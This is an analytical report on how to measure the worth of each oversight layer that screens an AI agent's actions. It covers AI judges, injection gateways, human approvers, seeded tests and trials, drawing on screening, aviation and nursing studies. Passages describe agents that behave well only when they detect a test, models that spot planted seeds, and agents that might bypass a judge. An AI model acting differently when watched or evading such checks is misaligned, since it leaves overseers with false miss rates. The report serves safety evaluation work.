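Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied the effect of removing a layer from Barbican, a gateway their group built to screen an agent's tool calls for planted instructions. In a test of 25,000 prompts, the gateway's early stages sent 7,453 borderline ones to a small classifier. The classifier's apparent contribution depended on what the gateway did with those prompts when the classifier was off.

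| Treatment of borderline prompts without the classifier | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Allow them unless a later check objects | 674 |
| Leave them unresolved, so that a default rule blocks most of them | 135 |
| Treat them all as attacks | 12 |

The classifier looks valuable because all but one of the 674 changes were for the worse, but the 12 changes in the last row were all improvements. Under Barbican's rules, a "harmless" verdict could release only 152 of the borderline prompts, and all 152 were attacks. Even a perfect classifier could therefore do no better than blocking every borderline prompt. Using a much stronger classifier made almost no difference.

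Half the prompts in this test were attacks. Ordinary traffic would probably include more harmless borderline cases, so blocking them all would cause more false alarms. But the result shows that a firm needs to decide what will happen to the cases a layer handles before it can estimate the loss from removing it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that 16 of the evaluations measured parts' contributions by removing or isolating them. Only one fully stated what happened to the removed part's inputs.

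When a judge refers an uncertain case to a person, the action is stopped only if that person refuses it. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 referred 8 harmful actions that the other three judges all let through. If the reviewers refuse all 8, removing either GPT-5.5 or the reviewers loses the same 8 catches. Adding the two losses gives 16, twice the real number. Adding up the losses from removing checks one at a time therefore overvalues checks that need each other and undervalues those that can replace each other.

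Across the whole stack, 14 of the 560 harmful actions drew at least one referral and no block, which is 5 a year at 200 demands a year. If reviewers stopped all of them, closing the review queue would cost $250,000 a year at the invented loss per miss. If reviewers refused only 14%, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did, closing it would cost $35,000 a year. Either way, the loss would appear as more misses by the judges, although the judges had not changed.

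A referral offers little protection if nobody acts on it. In another test of *SAFESHIELD*, the input check still recorded which requests it would reject, but the system no longer enforced the rejections. The system then stopped 54% of 200 harmful requests, down from 81.5%.

Cutting the number of reviewers can also reduce a judge's value, even if the review queue stays open. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When that limit fell from 50 reviews to 10, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 22% to 56%, even with the best choice of which actions to refer. When every action went to the reviewer, the share was 39% with the limit of 50 and 69% with the limit of 10. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires and used deliberately difficult cases, so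 the percentages are not forecasts.

A firm that cuts its review staff should therefore reconsider which cases the judge refers. If it closes the queue, it can treat every referral as a block. That would keep the 14 catches but also block any harmless actions the judge refers, so the firm needs to count those before it decides.

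## Measuring what a layer catches in operation

The estimates so far of what a firm loses by removing a layer come from test sets, in which every layer judged every action and someone had already labeled the harmful ones. A live stack usually provides neither the full set of judgments nor the labels, and a firm's real demands may differ from those in any test. To estimate the loss in operation, the firm can log what every layer would have done, estimate joint misses from the overlap in what the layers catch, plant known harmful cases, or remove a layer from part of its traffic.

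### Logging every layer's verdict

Most stacks stop at the first block, so the number of catches logged for each layer depends on the order of the layers. In Yang's test, the rule filter stopped 485 of the 560 demands, Claude Opus stopped 501, and the two overlapped on 433 (counting "review" as a catch). The table shows what three different logs would contain.

| How the stack runs | Filter's logged catches | Opus's logged catches |
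|---|---|---|
| Filter first, stopping at the first block | 485 | 68 |
| Opus first, stopping at the first block | 52 | 501 |
| Both on every action | 485, of which 52 are unique | 501, of which 68 are unique |

The last layer's count is exactly its number of unique catches, while the first layer's count also includes catches the other layer would have made. Removing Opus would lose more catches than removing the filter, even though the filter, when it runs first, catches 485 and Opus catches 68. A reviewer comparing those counts might wrongly conclude that Opus adds little.

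The firm can fix this by running every layer on each action, even after one layer has blocked it. The stack still blocks the action at once, and the remaining layers run only for the record. A person then reviews the actions that exactly one layer stopped and decides whether each was a unique catch or a false alarm. The yearly number of unique catches is the D × (J₀ − J₁) in the formula for a layer's value, so the firm can multiply it by the loss per miss without knowing how many demands reached the stack or how many got through.

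This requires extra model calls only for blocked actions, because an action that no layer blocks has already passed through all of them. Human reviewers are more expensive, but the firm can send them a random tenth of the blocked actions and multiply the results by ten. The reviewers should not know that another layer has already blocked an action, because they would then be more likely to block it too.

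*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a mammography study with a similar design, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists and an AI system read the examinations, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because all three readers gave separate verdicts, the researchers could compare several combinations of readers on the same women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, one radiologist and the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

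The log contains no sign of a harmful action that every layer allowed. It also can't show how people would behave if a layer were removed. An approver who knows that an AI judge has already checked every command may read less carefully than one who works alone.

### How much a record of zero proves

A layer may have no unique catches in the log. In Yang's test, Haiku, Opus and Sonnet each made none when run beside the other three judges, with "review" counted as a catch. Such a result could be bad luck in a limited number of demands, so it doesn't prove that the layer is useless.

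Suppose a layer makes a unique catch on a share r of demands. The chance that it makes none in n demands is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a record of zero is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

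Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 560 demands it gives 0.54%, and solving the equation exactly gives 0.53%.

At the invented figure of 200 demands a year, a rate of 0.53% would mean 1.07 unique catches a year. If a miss costs $50,000, those catches would be worth about $53,000. The layer costs $60,000, so 560 demands without a unique catch are just enough to justify removing it. If a miss cost $500,000, the layer could be worth up to $530,000 a year, and the same record would not justify removing it.

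A simple formula gives the length of record that a firm needs. A layer with yearly cost C pays for itself if it makes C ÷ L unique catches a year, where L is the loss per miss. After T years without one, the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate at 3 ÷ T a year. The record therefore has to last at least

T = 3 × L ÷ C

| Loss per miss | Years without a unique catch before removal is justified |
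|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.5 |
| $500,000 | 25 |
| $10 million | 500 |

The number of demands a year doesn't appear in the formula. A busier firm collects evidence faster, but its layer also has more chances to recover its cost.

The rule assumes that the layers stay the same and that future demands will resemble past ones. Because firms often replace their models, even a 2.5-year record would cover several different stacks. When misses are expensive, the log won't provide enough evidence in time, so the firm has to create demands of its own.

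### Estimating joint misses from the overlap

A firm that wants to know how much harm still gets through needs to estimate how many cases no layer caught. Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know the size of an animal population but can't see every animal. In *capture-recapture*, they catch some animals, mark them and let them go. Later they catch a second group and count how many are marked. If they marked 100 animals and 10 of the 50 in the second group are marked, about a fifth of the population is marked, so the total is about 500.

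Software engineers adopted the method to estimate how many defects remained in a program or document after several people had inspected it. Each inspector takes the place of a trapping day, and a defect that two inspectors both find counts as recaptured. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates this use to 1992.

For two oversight layers, the inputs are the catches that each made alone and the catches they shared, after someone has removed the false alarms. The estimate is

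joint misses = (catches by A only × catches by B only) ÷ shared catches

Yang's test is a good check on the method because the real number of joint misses is known. The filter caught 52 cases that Opus missed, Opus caught 68 that the filter missed, and both caught 433. The method estimates 52 × 68 ÷ 433, or about 8, joint misses, and the real number is 7. Haiku and Opus each caught 30 cases that the other missed, and both caught 471. The method estimates 30 × 30 ÷ 471, or about 2, joint misses, but the real number is 29.

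The second estimate is so low because Opus stopped 94% of the demands that Haiku stopped, and the formula applies the same rate to those that Haiku missed. Opus stopped 30 of Haiku's misses, so the formula gives a total of about 32 misses, 2 of which got past both judges. Haiku actually missed 59, and Opus stopped only about half of them. Capture-recapture uses the multiplication rule in reverse, so it goes wrong for the same pairs of layers. A firm relying on it would think its two judges let through 0.4% of demands when the real rate was 5.2%.

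Inspections by people produce errors in the same direction. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre. The inspectors had read eight requirements documents, each with between 15 and 29 known defects. Most of the estimates were too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough to be useful. Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the *jackknife*, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, for k checks,

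joint misses = (k − 1) ÷ k × cases that exactly one check caught

The table applies both versions to Yang's counts. Yang does not report these estimates, but they follow from the published numbers.

| Checks | Real joint misses | Estimate if misses are unrelated | Jackknife estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter and Opus | 7 | 8 | 60 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 2 | 30 |
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 | Less than 1 | 29 |
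| All four judges | 5 | Less than 1 | 16 |

The jackknife estimate is very close for two or three Anthropic judges but far too high for the filter and Opus. A firm would need to know how strongly its layers' misses overlap to choose the right version, which is usually what it is trying to find out. When both layers are AI judges, it is safest to treat the simple estimate as a minimum.

The firm could instead search for joint misses by auditing a random sample of the actions that every layer allowed. This works only if such misses are fairly common. If 1 allowed action in 100,000 is harmful (an invented figure), auditors would have to read about 300,000 actions, by the rule of three, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

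### Seeded tests at airports

A *seeded test* puts a known harmful case into the live stream and records which layers catch it, so auditors don't have to search for the case themselves. Briand and colleagues trace the idea in software to Harlan Mills, who in 1972 proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. If testers found 80% of the planted defects, they had presumably found about 80% of the real ones. Critics replied that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones.

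Airports have used seeded tests for many years. Their X-ray machines run software called *threat image projection* (TIP), which inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The security screener presses a button when something looks suspicious. The system then shows whether the threat was artificial, and if so, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image. Inserted threats usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags.

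Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), examined whether screeners' results on inserted images reflect how well they find real threats. They compared four years of data from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners, with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on inserted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

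However, screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the inserted ones. They passed 79% of the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of inserted threats to find 90% of real ones. Seeded tests are therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for measuring how often they miss a real threat. An AI firm should be similarly cautious about using a miss rate from seeded tests directly to calculate yearly losses.

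The tests also became less informative as scores rose. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough to distinguish stronger from weaker screeners with acceptable reliability. In the last half-year, it took 189. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they became familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

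Seeds can also change the performance they measure. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and one purpose of TIP is to make threats appear more often. If a firm plants dangerous commands to keep its human approvers alert, the miss rate it measures will apply only while it keeps planting them.

### Seeded tests for an AI stack

Anthropic's approval experiment was a seeded test run in a test environment, where a missed command did no damage. A firm that wants to plant seeds in its live system needs a library of harmful actions and a safe way to insert them. Its software would add a seed to the stream of proposed actions, collect every layer's verdict, and then discard the seed regardless of the verdicts. The label that marks the action as a seed must be stored where no layer can read it. The firm also has to delete missed seeds from the agents' shared records, because other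 agents may copy an action that appears to be accepted work.

Seeding gives a miss rate for each layer and for the whole stack, measured over a known number of demands. If a layer misses 10 of 100 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 5% to 18%. With 100 misses in 1,000 seeds, it narrows to between 8% and 12%. A firm with 200 real demands a year would need five years to collect 1,000, but it could plant that many seeds in a week.

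All these figures depend on the seeds resembling real demands. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched X-ray images that included 600 from an airport's threat image projection (TIP) system. About one in six of the inserted threats looked artificial. For example, a bomb might lie at an odd angle in a tray where a laptop and a belt lay flat. Misaligned threats like this were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through solid objects were not. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the misaligned images, the airport's miss rate on TIP would have risen slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

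Giveaways can have a much larger effect on AI judges. Yang ran the DeepSeek judge twice on a collection with 87 demands, once with the human-written description of each action and once without it. Including the descriptions cut the judge's missed demands from 5 to 0 and its false alarms from 22% of harmless actions to 9%. On another collection, the descriptions made almost no difference. A firm therefore can't assume that its seeds are free of giveaways just because one set was.

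Seeds that are too easy make the stack look safer than it is and each layer look less useful. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of real demands, and their misses are unrelated. The second layer's unique catches are then 9% of demands, or 18 a year. If each layer misses only 1% of the seeds, its unique catches fall to about 1% of seeds, which suggests only 2 a year. An efficiency review based on easy seeds is therefore biased towards removing layers.

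A capable model may also recognise a seed from details that a person would overlook, such as a file name that sounds invented, a customer database with ten rows, or a command unrelated to the rest of the session. If an AI judge is stricter whenever it recognises a test, the firm can learn little from its miss rate on seeds about its miss rate on real actions. When the firm is testing an agent instead, an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test will make fewer harmful attempts than in normal work, so the firm will underestimate its yearly demands.

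Adapting seeds from real incidents and near misses makes them harder to recognise. The firm can also give a separate model a mixture of seeds and real actions and ask it to pick out the seeds. The mixture needs to include real harmful actions, since otherwise the model could succeed by noticing which actions are harmful. If the model does better than chance, the layers may be able to recognise the seeds too.

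Even good seeds test only the part of the system they pass through. Buser and colleagues point out that TIP measures how well screeners read X-ray images, while covert tests also cover bag searches and pat-downs. Similarly, a seed sent directly to an AI judge doesn't test whether the agent could have avoided the judge. To test that, the firm needs occasional exercises in which someone tries to get a harmful action through the whole system.

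### Removing a layer in a controlled trial

The most direct way to measure a layer's value is to remove it for a random share of the traffic and compare the harm with and without it. The largest example in this area comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI system could replace much of the second reading.

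*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which the developers had calibrated to be about a tenth of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas in the images with higher scores. The software failed for 342 women, whose examinations received the usual double reading.

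| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening in the AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman. The false-positive rate was practically the same in both groups.

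The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They include cancers that the readers missed, though some will have grown since the examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gave the final results. Women screened with AI support had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

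The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The confidence interval's upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, which is true of the women in the trial, but the confidence interval includes both a substantial fall and a moderate rise. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that the new method prevents interval cancers than that it is not much worse.

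The higher detection rate may also overstate the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. An AI firm would have the same problem if it judged a new layer by how many actions it blocked instead of by the damage that still occurred.

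MASAI also changed two things at once by removing most of the second readings and giving the remaining radiologists an AI assistant. It therefore supports replacing the old arrangement with the new one but does not show what the second radiologist was worth. Similarly, a firm that dismissed its human approvers on the day it installed a better AI judge could not separate the effects of the two changes.

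### When a trial is worth running

A trial can detect changes in behaviour that a log can't. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will read an image may take more care over it or rely too much on the AI's marks, and either effect would show up in the trial's results.

Trials, however, need a lot of data. Suppose the firm in the running example randomly sends half its actions through Opus and Haiku and half through Opus alone. Yang's figures suggest miss rates of 5.2% with both judges and 10.5% with Opus alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 400 demands in each group, which would take four years at 200 demands a year. In that time, the group without Haiku would have about 21 more losses than it would with Haiku, at an invented cost of $1.1 million. If the firm instead ran both judges on every action and logged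 their verdicts, it would identify the catches unique to Haiku as they happened, without letting any of them through.

The MASAI researchers had good conditions for a trial. Interval cancers are common enough that 175 occurred among 100,000 women, and it was uncertain which group would do better. Hernström and colleagues also note that an analysis of the first 80,000 women had already checked that AI-supported reading was not finding fewer cancers. A firm may have similar conditions if its agent often makes small, reversible mistakes, such as sending a routine email to the wrong colleague.

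A trial like MASAI is impractical for rare catastrophes. If a firm expected one disaster every ten years, it would take 1,750 years to observe as many events as there were in MASAI. A shorter trial would probably record no disasters in either group, which would look like evidence that the layer was unnecessary. If the layer did matter, the firm might learn this only after a disaster that the layer was meant to prevent.

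For such harms, a firm can study how people behave without a layer while leaving its protection in place. It could hide the AI judge's verdicts from a random half of its human approvers but let the judge keep blocking actions. The firm could then compare how many seeded commands each group catches. The approvers would still know that the judge existed, so the experiment would capture only part of the change in behaviour that removing it could cause.

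## Whether a second human reviewer adds protection

Most of the calculations so far treat a layer's miss rate as fixed, so an extra layer may waste money but can't let more harm through. That is reasonable for two AI judges that never see each other's verdicts. But people usually know when a colleague will check the same thing, and some check less carefully as a result. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a task as part of a team than alone. This effect is the best argument for cutting some duplicate reviews, because a second reviewer who makes the first one careless may add little or no protection.

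### How much loafing cancels out a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20% of harmful actions, but two reviewers who know about each other miss 35% each (invented figures). If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, of harmful actions. This is still better than one reviewer working alone, but about three times the 4% they would miss if both stayed as careful as they were alone.

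Correlated misses can remove the remaining benefit. For two reviewers with the same miss rate p, the definition of φ gives

joint miss rate = p² + φ × p(1 − p)

If each reviewer's miss rate (p) is 0.35, their joint miss rate reaches 20% when the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.34. At any higher correlation, the two reviewers together let through more than a single reviewer did alone.

The table applies this to a firm whose AI judge is Claude Opus. By Yang's figures, 21.1 of the 200 yearly demands get past Opus and reach the reviewers. The values are based on the invented $50,000 per miss and the assumption that reviewers find these actions no harder to judge than others.

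| Reviewers | Joint miss rate | Losses a year | Yearly value of the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 4.2 | |
| Two, both as careful as when alone | 4% | 0.8 | $169,000 |
| Two, both loafing, misses unrelated | 12% | 2.6 | $82,000 |
| Two, both loafing, φ of 0.34 | 20% | 4.2 | $0 |

If the second reviewer costs $60,000 a year (also invented), a φ of only 0.09 between two loafing reviewers eliminates the net value. Without any correlation, loafing would have to raise each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 45% to make the pair no better than one reviewer working alone.

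### Experiments with pairs of inspectors

Some of the clearest loafing occurs when two people monitor the same automated process at once. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people checked an automated system's decisions in a simulated chemical plant. They checked less in pairs than alone. In one experiment, the two members of a pair together checked no significantly larger share of the decisions than a person working alone.

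Cymek's own experiments concern people who check one after the other. The participants searched grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a hidden letter E. Only 32 of the 320 images contained one. In the first experiment, 60 people worked alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. Those in pairs knew that they had a partner but never saw the partner's marks. (The partners' computers were not really connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.)

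Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets, while the first and second inspectors in pairs found 50% and 46%, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs found 71% on average, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people with the solo hit rate. The averages imply a φ of about 0.07 between partners, far below the 0.43 for Haiku and Opus. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

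In the second experiment, with 57 people, a script placed marks that second inspectors believed came from their partner. The script marked targets correctly for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, which left nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for solo inspectors. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Second inspectors found 34% of the unmarked targets, about the same as the 36% for solo inspectors, and pairs found 67%.

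Loafing was stronger in an earlier pair of experiments by Cymek and Manzey, in which participants did two other tasks at the same time. Second inspectors checked substantially less and missed more defects when they received the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, but kept checking when they didn't. Pairs found more defects than individuals in both cases. Someone who approves an agent's commands between other jobs is probably more like these participants than like people who only search images.

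The partner's reliability can also affect how carefully a reviewer works. Cymek cites a study in which people spent less time and missed more errors when they reviewed a document after a very reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. In a metal inspection test, participants who had heard that their partner was highly experienced did not slacken. The partner had found only 66% of the flaws, and participants could see that their own work was needed. Improving the first check may therefore weaken the second, so a firm can't assume that a reviewer's miss rate will stay the same after it installs a better AI judge.

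### People who check after a machine

Loafing behind a machine is closely related to *automation bias*, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The paper warns that this tendency can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others saw marks they believed a robot arm in the same room had made. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but five defects were left unmarked in the last quarter. Students who saw the marks found 3.3 of those five on average, a miss rate of 34%, while students working alone found 4.2, a miss rate of 15%.

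Both groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about the same amount of it. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. A firm that measures only how long its reviewers spend on each action could miss this problem. The result needs repeating with more people, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

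Even a less attentive person added a good deal of protection. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects (5.2%), and adding a person who missed 34% of those lowered the joint miss rate to 1.8%. A person who stayed as attentive as the solo inspectors would have lowered it to 0.8%. If the same miss rates held for the 21.1 demands that get past Opus, keeping the reviewer fully attentive would prevent another 3.9 losses a year, worth $196,000.

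In a flight simulation described in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, adding a second person did not correct for automation bias. The 144 participants, again students, worked in 48 pairs or alone. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. It failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, although participants knew that the gauges and map were always right.

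On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crew size made no significant difference to either number. If two people had each missed 1.85 events independently, a pair would have missed only about 0.6. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so they were not monitoring full-time, but few second reviewers in a firm review full-time either.

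In a separate experiment with 80 students, Skitka found that the aid still helped overall. People with the aid responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for people without it, even though they missed more of the six events it failed to announce (2.4, compared with 0.2). A firm that finds its approvers have become careless since it installed an AI judge should therefore compare the whole stack's performance before and after, not only the approvers'.

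In Anthropic's 2026 approval experiment, testers approving an agent's commands refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. Because the testers were not reviewing the classifier's decisions, this gap suggests that some commands were hard for both to judge, rather than that the testers loafed. With refusal rates this low, the 20% miss rate in the invented example could be far too optimistic for people who approve commands out of habit.

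If one such approver misses 95% of what gets past the AI judge, two whose misses are unrelated would miss 90%. For the firm with Opus, the second approver would prevent about one loss a year, worth $52,000, but would cost $60,000. Splitting the queue between the two approvers might be better, since the testers became less careful as they reviewed more prompts. Two tired approvers, each refusing 5% as the testers did late in their sessions, would together stop at most about 10%, while one fresh approver would stop about 17%.

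### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have far more experience than AI firms with assigning two people to check the same thing. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an *independent* double check, each nurse works out separately whether the drug, dose and patient are right. In a *primed* check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by naming the drug and dose and asking the second to confirm them.

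In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required independent double checks for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do them. Nurses did an independent check on only 36 of the 3,563 (1%), a primed check on 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none on the rest.

The required checks had no detectable benefit. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without a complete one. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so a moderate benefit remains possible. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, and this time cost the hospital an estimated 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

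Where policy let nurses decide whether a dose needed a double check, the doses that got one had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37 for those that didn't. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which would make those checks more useful than routine ones. But the checks weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the doses could also explain the result.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. Of the three good-quality studies, one found a significant reduction, one did not, and one measured only whether nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks, so a finding of no reduction could mean either that double checks don't work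 or that nurses rarely did them properly.

The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three wards in Australia. Double checks there reduced recorded errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, a 29% fall that amounts to less than one error per 1,000 checks. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which Koyama and colleagues say probably missed many errors. In a small simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of pairs assigned to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those assigned to single-check. But the two groups handled different drugs, so the check may not be the only reason for the difference.

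A randomised trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, provides the evidence on independent checks that the earlier studies lacked. 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in simulated sessions with 640 chances to detect a planted error. Each pair of nurses used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order. The last two columns below follow from the published detection rates.

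| Nurses | Errors missed, single check | Errors missed, double check | Expected if two nurses were independent | Effective number of nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 22% | 11% | 1.4 |
| Experienced | 37% | 18% | 14% | 1.7 |
| Under five years' experience | 27% | 33% | 7% | 0.8 |

Overall, the second nurse added about as much protection as a second AI judge did in Yang's test, where pairs were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers. The increase in misses among early-career nurses could be due to chance. But those nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker of a pair, which is what social loafing would produce. Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. According to the trial report, independent double checks may be unsuitable as a universal rule, and better training for single checks may use resources more effectively.

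A firm can't tell from its records whether its double reviews are independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of how nurses follow double-checking policies, warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital safety simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. Likewise, two approvals in an AI agent's log may come from one person who read the command and another who approved it after seeing only that a colleague had.

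### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure, in three ways:

- **Common-mode error.** Each additional guard might be an insider working for the attackers, and one insider can defeat the whole force.
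- **Social shirking.** Guards make less effort because they expect others to act.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take more risks.

The insider problem is less serious when any reviewer can block an action, because a dishonest reviewer can't release one that an honest colleague refuses. The problem returns if either reviewer's approval is enough, since an attacker then has two accounts to steal instead of one.

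Overcompensation applies more directly. A firm with two reviewers may feel safe enough to give its agent access to more systems. In the example where both reviewers loaf and their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer cuts the joint miss rate from 20% to 12%. If the firm's new confidence led to 63% more harmful attempts, losses would return to their original level.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's performance but shows that Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends heavily on an assumed number. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumes that each additional guard lowers it by 15%, or by 5%, of its current level. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force, calculated from these assumptions.

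| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in every version, including Sagan's. The models give conflicting results for the third and later guards, so shirking alone is a better argument against a long chain of approvals than against a second reviewer. But all three columns are based on guards failing independently, and a strong enough correlation between failures would change the result for two guards as well.

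Bunn also notes that extra people can make each other more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while a larger force may stay and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to any task in which a single insider could cause a disaster. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that a system could backfire under the model's assumptions, but not how often real systems do. Bunn proposes measuring the effect of extra people in exercises with mock attackers. A firm can measure the effect of a second reviewer by sending seeded harmful actions to reviewers who work alone and to reviewers who work in pairs.

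### Conditions under which a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer is more likely to add protection if neither reviewer sees the other's verdict. This *blinding* prevented loafing in both settings Cymek describes, and in one mammography study it slightly increased both cancer detections and false alarms. The evidence that blinding improves the pair's result is less consistent, since Cymek's pairs found 71% of targets with blinding and 67% without.

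Blinding is harder when human reviewers come after an AI judge. If they receive only actions that the judge has allowed, they know its verdict before they start. A firm can mix in some unmarked actions that the judge has blocked, and keep those blocked whatever the reviewers decide.

Blinded reviewers can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. Both members of Skitka's two-person crews watched the same display and received the same faulty prompts. Two people who read a script comment that calls a live database a test copy may both believe it, just as two AI judges might. One of them could instead look up the database in the hosting account and see that customers used it an hour ago. The comment doesn't influence that check, but the lookup takes extra time.

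Each reviewer also needs to be accountable for their own verdict, because people tend to loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what. In Cymek's second experiment, first inspectors, whose marks were supposed to go to a partner, spent 17% longer on each image than people working alone, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A firm can record both verdicts before combining them and score each reviewer separately on seeded actions.

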